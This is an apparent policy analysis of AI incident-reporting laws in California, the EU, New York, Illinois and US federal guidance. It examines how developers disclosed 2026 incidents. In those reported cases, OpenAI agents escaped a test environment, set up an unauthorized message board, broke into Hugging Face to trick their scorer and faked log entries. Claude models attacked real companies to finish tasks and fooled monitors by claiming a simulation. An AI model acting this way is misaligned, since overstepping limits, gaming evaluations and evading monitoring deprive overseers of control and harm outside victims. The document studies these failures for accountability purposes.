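A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which leaves a gap. Suppose a model under test gains control of the valves at a chemical plant but hasn't hurt anyone yet. Unless the model also deceived its developer, the event may fit none of the four definitions, so SB 53 might not require the developer to report it, even though it should be reported.

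The report can be short. Cal OES must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A useful report would also include the model's version, the people harmed and the steps taken to stop the harm, though the statute doesn't list these. Developers can amend a report later, so they don't need to finish investigating before they file.

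Members of the public can use the same portal. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES promises confidentiality to both developers and the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The accounting firm that found an AI agent guessing its passwords could file a report there, but it might not get a response.

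Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public sees only a summary. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymizing them may be hard because few companies train models this large. If only one incident occurs in a year, readers could probably guess which company was involved unless Cal OES leaves out most of the details.

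SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to. A fine requires a lawsuit by the attorney general and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

The statute also lets Cal OES designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and violating it would count as violating California's law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers that opt in.

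### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable models. People often confuse them because both use the term "serious incident" and have similar deadlines.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, to notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, 2025). According to Mondaq (2025), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Indirect harm includes an injury caused when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment. Providers that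 already report such incidents under certain other EU laws, including the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, generally need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

Article 55 covers *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance, turns that phrase into deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

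| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer must report a death or a disruption of infrastructure if it reasonably suspects that the model was the cause. It then has to send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers have more time to report a death than a data breach, which can keep spreading while they write the report.

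The Article 55 duties apply now. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

Article 73's reporting requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. However, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the postponement as covering obligations under Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a strict reading its date may not have changed. The practical difference is probably small, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. Still, a provider whose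 hiring tool does serious harm in early 2027 should ask a lawyer whether it has to report the incident.

The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. The Commission published it with a reporting template in September 2025, took comments until November 7, and still offers the draft for download on the page that introduced it. Providers can use the draft to prepare, but its examples may change.

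### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The definitions of a critical safety incident and of catastrophic risk now largely follow California's, but developers must report within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce detailed rules, so the details may still change. The public can also report incidents, and the form covers the same four items as California's, according to IRMI. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison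 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first of the three laws to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance.

Law firms disagree about when reporting starts in Illinois. Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the rules on safety frameworks and audits following later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 for several duties, including incident reporting. A developer that is ready for New York's rules will be nearly ready for Illinois's, so preparing for the earlier date takes little extra work.

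### The federal channel

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report incidents with their models. In October 2026, the government began to build a reporting channel after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real government form. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, calling this a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty for failing to disclose.

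A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has said it is considering mandatory reporting. The task force has until February 1, 2027, 120 days from October 4, to make its recommendations.

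On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's stated or implied limits. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) gives some of the document's examples, including moving physical machinery or making financial transactions without authorization. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

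Developers are asked to share both kinds of event with NIST and the NSA. They must still report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where existing law requires it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them and emails out a customer list, the agencies treat the action as instructed. This distinction helps researchers studying how often models exceed their instructions unprompted. It matters much less to the customers whose data was leaked, and a developer that used only this definition to decide what to report would not report the leak.

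### When the clock starts

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the event, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undetected. On July 18, 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this 72 days later, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. A 48-hour deadline would not have started until the end of September, so better monitoring would have helped the police more than a shorter deadline.

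The laws also differ on how much a developer must know before the reporting period starts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which a cautious lawyer might place at the end of an internal investigation. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That wording leaves less room for delay. A developer that operates in both states should record when anyone on its staff first had good reason to suspect an incident, and count both deadlines from then.

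Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a large developer discovers that a model under test has escaped its controls and attacked a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The model is on sale in the United States and Europe. If patients are still in danger, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to alert the authorities under California's law. New York's report is due by Thursday morning, as is Illinois's if its reporting rules are in force by then. The EU's report is due by Saturday under its five-day deadline for cyberattacks, but the developer might have only two days if the attack did irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. California's ordinary report is due on January 19.

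The simplest approach for a developer is to write one factual account for the earliest deadline and adapt it for the others. The account should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects, because five authorities may compare versions.

### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good case for checking the definitions because it was clearly serious but is not known to have physically hurt anyone.

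| Definition | Does the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state, though the fourth kind is arguable |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not, for the same reasons |
| EU, Article 73 | No |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Probably, with a five-day deadline |
| Federal control incident | Yes |

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026). A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

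The statute supports Snow on the first three kinds of incident. The first requires that someone tampered with or stole model weights and caused an injury, and neither happened. The second requires a catastrophe. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three listed types of conduct, but the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The third requires a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but nobody was killed or injured.

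It is less clear whether the fourth kind applies. The law excludes deceptive behavior only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. According to an independent report by the research nonprofit METR, the models also faked parts of their activity logs, which the test wasn't designed to elicit and which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring.

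The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". A skeptic could argue that the models were only trying to get the answers to a test. But models that can break into another company and falsify the record of it have shown two abilities needed for a catastrophic cyberattack. The state's reading is defensible, but OpenAI could also have justified filing a report. Snow may not have known about the logs, because METR's report appeared in late August, after he had spoken.

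Some people had expected the law to cover events like this one. A California Senate press release about the bill gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning that someone had to be injured. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

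In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't apply because a hacking test is not a high-risk system as the Act defines it. The Code of Practice fits better, since it sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. It may still not apply, because at least one of the models was unreleased and the Act mainly governs models on the market. Also, a cyberattack is not itself one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, so OpenAI could argue that the attack did no serious harm to property or to anyone's rights. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. KQED's account doesn't name those authorities.

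The federal definition fits best, although the agencies published it three months after the breach. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue", because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. Her objection to the word is fair, but the breach still fits the definition, because OpenAI told the models to hack within a closed environment and the definition covers actions outside the intended scope of a task, whatever the reason for them.

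### High thresholds and low ones

The best argument for a high threshold is that it makes the duty clear, since a developer can usually tell within hours whether somebody has died. Few events qualify, so officials can read each report closely and engineers can spend their time fixing problems instead of documenting them for the state. The fourth definition in SB 53 is demanding but also vague, which makes the duty somewhat less clear.

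Under this threshold, the state learns about a danger only after it has hurt people, which fits badly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts on AI too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, but a threshold that the year's most prominent AI incident did not meet produces little of it.

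A high threshold also makes it hard for the state to tell whether companies are obeying the law, because a lack of reports could mean either that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are failing to report it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Those who want a low reporting threshold care most about near misses. Hoefer argues that many near misses reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than the single failure revealed by an accident. He also cites the think tank GovAI, which recommends that governments collect near misses and find ways to encourage early, candid reports.

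The usual objection to a low reporting threshold is that the state would receive too many reports, but that depends on what it asks for. According to the Mitiga executive in TechRadar, four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents in training or tests between July and October 2026, and his own tally suggests the true figure is above 80. That would be about 20 cases a month, or five per company, which a small team could read. But if the state wanted a report of every dangerous chatbot answer, a single flaw like the paracetamol one could produce thousands of reports a day. The state could therefore keep a low threshold workable by asking for one report per flaw for bad answers, and one report per event when a model acts outside its limits.

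Getting companies to report candidly is harder than handling a large number of reports. A good report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know the same things. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. If the reporting threshold is low, companies will write many more reports, and their lawyers will have more reason to put as little as possible in each one. A broad duty to report could also discourage testing, because a company that looks for fewer failures has fewer to report. Confidentiality helps a little, but SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to other state agencies, and its exemption from public records requests does not guarantee that reports will stay out of court.

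The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of report, so it makes sense to have both. Developers could report quickly whenever a model harms someone or gets into an outsider's systems, and report near misses in batches. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and they could include a list of near misses with it. The state could also promise not to fine companies based on that list, while keeping the power to punish those that hide a serious incident.

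### Proposals to change California's law

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on August 3 for governments to make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

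OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of those incidents, covering only model conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. Anthropic's visa applications apparently would not, since the form was public and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Neither would an escape that stayed inside the developer's network, although a warning would be most useful at that stage. According to KQED, OpenAI had disclosed another escape a day before the Hugging Face one, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub. On the facts reported, that escape would probably fall outside the definition too.

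The request is still significant. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has criticized OpenAI's conduct during the debate over SB 53, welcomed the company's acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of extending reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16, recommends that developers report more kinds of safety incident and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill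 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommends requiring independent testing throughout a model's development and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

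A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's or Illinois's. It seems reasonable for a first notice, as long as developers can still amend their reports, but it would be too short for a full explanation. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and a developer in OpenAI's position might know on the second day only that its model was probably responsible. The wider definition matters more than the faster deadline, because under the present definition OpenAI had no duty to report the breach to Cal OES, whether the deadline was 48 hours or 15 days.

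The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026. Until a bill passes, developers in California should follow the 15-day deadline and the four existing definitions. They can also report more than the law requires. SB 53 explicitly encourages reports about models below its computing threshold, and a developer unsure about the fourth definition loses little by sending Cal OES a short, confidential note.

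## Publishing an account of an incident

Under incident-reporting laws, reports mostly go to officials, who keep them confidential. The public usually learns what a model did because the developer chooses to publish, a victim speaks up or a journalist finds out. A developer that is free to stay silent has to decide whether to publish, when, how much to reveal, and who outside the company will check the account. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced these decisions in the summer of 2026, and each first published an explanation that turned out to be partly wrong.

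### What should trigger publication

It helps if a developer decides in advance what will trigger publication, because the people deciding after an incident may be embarrassed by it. The developer can base the trigger on the harm done, the type of behavior, or a fixed list of events.

A harm trigger, which requires disclosure only when an incident causes harm, is the easiest to defend, since few people would argue that a company may keep quiet about a break-in or an injury. But it does not cover incidents that ended well by luck. For example, Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications. Hoefer explains that the model used the real form in May and August because a practice copy failed to load. Nobody processed the applications, so a harm trigger would not have required Anthropic to disclose them. The company disclosed the episode in October, at least four months after the first filings.

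With a behavior trigger, the developer publishes when a model behaves in a specified way, such as exceeding its task or hiding what it did, whatever the result. This makes warnings public earlier, but models depart from their instructions all the time, so somebody has to choose which cases matter. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and that the company had known for months and chosen not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. Both reasons may be sincere, but nobody outside the company could have assessed them while the case was secret.

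A fixed list of reportable events leaves less room for that kind of judgment. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on July 23, contains one that a developer could also adopt voluntarily. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* summarizes the bill as requiring developers to report any event that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. They would also have to report any loss of control, and any model that sabotaged a shutdown order or hid its capabilities or actions from monitors. Events during structured testing would be exempt. Any such list is limited to what its drafters imagined. The bill's draft is dated July 13, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face, and it would have exempted that attack because the models were taking a test.

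| Event | Harm trigger | Behavior trigger | The bill's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models break into Hugging Face during a test | Publish | Publish | Exempt |
| A model files 20 incomplete visa applications during a test | Probably stay silent | Publish | Exempt |
| A model in training hides its mistakes from users | Probably stay silent | Publish | Arguable, because hiding actions is on the list but testing is exempt |
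| A chatbot's wrong dose puts one person in hospital | Publish | Depends on whether a wrong answer counts | Not listed |

The best rule is probably a short list of incidents that the developer commits to publishing, with staff using judgment about the rest. The list would include any case, in testing or in ordinary use, where a model enters an outsider's systems without permission or contributes to a serious injury. A fixed list makes it harder for a company to talk itself out of publishing. Staff could also publish accounts of other behavior that developers would want to look for in their own models, which would cover events that nobody thought to list.

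### The Hugging Face breach

In the hacking test that led to the July breach, OpenAI ran its models as many separate agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published the first account of it. Most dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

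| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, which starts an unauthorized message board |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert goes off. Responders trace it to the hacking test and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
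| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage. Responders find that agents have taken over an internal system, and they take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes, without knowing whose model attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
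| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes a short account |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

Counting from July 11, OpenAI took 8 days to detect a problem, 9 to notify Hugging Face, 10 to tell the public and 46 to publish a full report. Once it knew that its models were responsible, it published a first account within about a day. Nearly all of the delay before that account was in detection, so a rule requiring faster publication would have made little difference.

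The earlier warnings make the detection record look worse. OpenAI staff saw the message board and the unauthorized internet access about 46 days before the break-in. The June alert came 14 days before it, and the July 5 alert 6 days before. The June responders recognized what the message board was, yet OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July outage, who could have kept the tests switched off, were unaware of it or of how much it mattered.

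OpenAI published two documents on August 26 that differ slightly on whether it should have responded earlier. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the accompanying blog post, says they "should have", which admits a failure and not just a missed opportunity.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good example of a short first account. The company described which systems the attacker had reached, what it had repaired, and what it was still checking. It advised users to replace their access tokens, gave an address for questions, and said it had informed the police. It also said it didn't know which model was behind the attack, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. Both suggestions were wrong, but Hugging Face had nothing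 to retract because it had said it didn't know.

### Anthropic's three intrusions, and a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, and it encouraged other developers to run similar searches.

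| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic doesn't notice |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes, and Anthropic begins its search |
| July 30 | After searching about 141,000 test runs, Anthropic discloses three intrusions |
| August | While gathering records for an outside review, Anthropic finds test runs that the search missed, and in them the January intrusion |
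| August 31 | Anthropic publishes an interim account with a revised explanation |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the fourth intrusion, withdraws part of its July explanation, and reports that it has notified everyone affected |

The nine days from July 21 to July 30 measure only how fast Anthropic could search once it had a reason to. The fourth intrusion had gone unnoticed for six to eight months, depending on the exact days in January and August.

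| Case | Event to detection | Event to notice | Event to first publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, by Hugging Face | 5 days at most | Its own systems | 5 days |
| Hugging Face breach, by OpenAI | 8 days | 9 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic's January intrusion | 6 to 8 months | About 8 months at most | 7 to 8 months |

After missing the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four intrusions and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out less severe cases. A month later Anthropic disclosed the visa applications along with several other unintended actions. The September statement may have been accurate, but a reader who took it to mean that nothing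 else had happened would have been wrong.

Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI are among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### What the accounts left out

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) named the victim, admitted responsibility and identified one of the models. But it gave no dates for the break-in or for its own detection, and did not mention the warnings in May and June. It correctly wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but readers couldn't tell that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

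The post also promoted the models, presenting the attack as evidence of their capability and inviting security teams to apply for access. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who warned about maintainers burning out, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* An account of an incident is a poor place to advertise, because readers have to wonder which facts the company included because they were impressive.

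Pressure for more detail grew quickly. On July 24, OpenAI promised a technical report but set no date, according to Fortune (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that a day later Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense. Late that month, Hugging Face published a 23-page analysis, and OpenAI added seven points to its original post. One was that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other services. Another was that the unreleased model, which OpenAI had called "pre-release" a week earlier, was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

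The August report filled many of these gaps. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report still omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's analysis, which included code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI quoted some of the agents' messages and reasoning in its blog post that day.

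More seriously, OpenAI did not explain why the warnings didn't stop the test. It reported that on-call staff let the test continue on June 27, but it was still reviewing its detection and response practices. This omission is reasonable seven weeks after the event, as long as OpenAI also publishes the results of the review.

Anthropic's September account was more open in two respects. The company published the full record of its most worrying test run, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 systems installed it. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's reading of the evidence. The company also published a test showing that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

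By contrast, OpenAI reported that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, and an attack is easier to catch after studying it. The outside reviews published so far with OpenAI's report don't confirm the claim, because they didn't cover the planned fixes.

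### What outside inquiry added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, to examine how its agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR's most important contribution was to correct the account of the agents' motive. OpenAI had written in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions, but METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. Their messages showed that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI later explained that its version of the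 scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

A company that accepted the first explanation might hide its answer keys more carefully and consider the problem solved. METR's explanation suggests that other developers should look for impossible tasks and for agents tampering with how people evaluate them. METR also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. In roughly 7% of the test records it examined, agents had faked some entries, though only in small experiments.

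The inquiry's scope matters as much as its findings. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, 18 of the 69 days from the first message on May 12 to the final alert on July 19. In practice, the researchers read almost nothing from before July 7. The inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the public has only the company's word on why nobody acted on the warnings.

The researchers also disclosed that they had far too much material to read and relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. More access helped. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, then almost 1,200 for the third visit after METR had pointed out the gaps.

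METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. METR could state at the top of the report whether the cuts hid anything important, and it wrote that they didn't, except where the text noted otherwise.

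It is reasonable to let a developer redact, because agents' records can contain working attack methods, other companies' passwords and legitimate trade secrets. But a right to remove anything non-public would also cover an embarrassing email, and METR's statement protects readers only if METR is willing to use it against the company. METR wrote that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some decisions in editing and negotiating the text, though it stood by its conclusions. A better agreement would limit redaction to listed categories, such as security, privacy and trade secrets, and let the evaluator publish how much the developer removed and whether the evaluator objected.

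Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR broader access. It runs for eight weeks at first and can continue if both sides agree. METR can examine records from outside the period of the four intrusions, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms should allow METR to examine decisions made before the intrusions, the main thing missing from the OpenAI inquiry. The redaction terms matter just as much, because they determine how much METR can publish.

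METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It proposes that companies track such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and study the training data. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted its research model before METR arrived, a sensible precaution that makes an experiment on the model harder to arrange. Anthropic's experience suggests that such experiments are worth doing.

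### Speed against accuracy

In July, Anthropic described three intrusions by its Claude models as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. The test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, and it repeatedly referred to a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real companies because it thought they were part of the exercise.

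Anthropic then reran the models from various points in the records, changing the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic now attributes the intrusions to the open connection and to two faults in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and a willingness to risk harm to finish it. Anthropic had already largely reached this view in its interim account of August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

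Anthropic wrote that it had been trying to publish quickly and should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. By then, lawmakers had received the first explanation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI lists a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz). Legislators who believed the letter had reason to think that better network settings would solve the problem.

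Waiting would have avoided an error in one part of Anthropic's account but delayed the whole account by 41 days. By publishing early, Anthropic told other developers to check their tests while many were still running similar ones. It might not have found the January intrusion if it had stayed silent, because staff discovered it while gathering records for METR.

Most of the claims that failed in the first accounts were explanations of why the models acted as they did. OpenAI and Anthropic both named the models, described the break-ins and identified the tests involved, and later work changed little of this. A developer can therefore publish such facts within days and treat the model's motives as an open question until someone has run experiments. It should still include causes, because other developers need to know what to check. The open internet connection was a real cause, and Anthropic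 was right to report it in July. Anthropic could have added that the connection explained how Claude reached real companies, but that it did not yet know why Claude had attacked them.

Counts need similarly careful wording. Anthropic's July figure of three was accurate for what its search had found, but readers could easily mistake it for the total. Anthropic would not have needed to issue a correction if it had written, "We found three in the records we searched, and our search may have missed some."

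### OpenAI's written rule

OpenAI adopted a written rule on September 16, two weeks after the report about the German wiki. Earlier that month it had said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It published the rule as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected behavior.

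The trigger is a type of behavior. OpenAI defines misalignment as behavior that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and their senior leaders decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

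| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, for complex cases or those that affect outsiders | None |

The short deadlines are an improvement. OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing, and it will now report a behavior even if it hasn't finished fixing it, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The article also gives discovery dates for some of OpenAI's first six cases. One discovered on August 9 took 38 days to reach the public, another from July 9 took 69, and at least two from May 25 took 114. Twelve business days from August 9 would have ended on August 25, about three weeks before OpenAI published.

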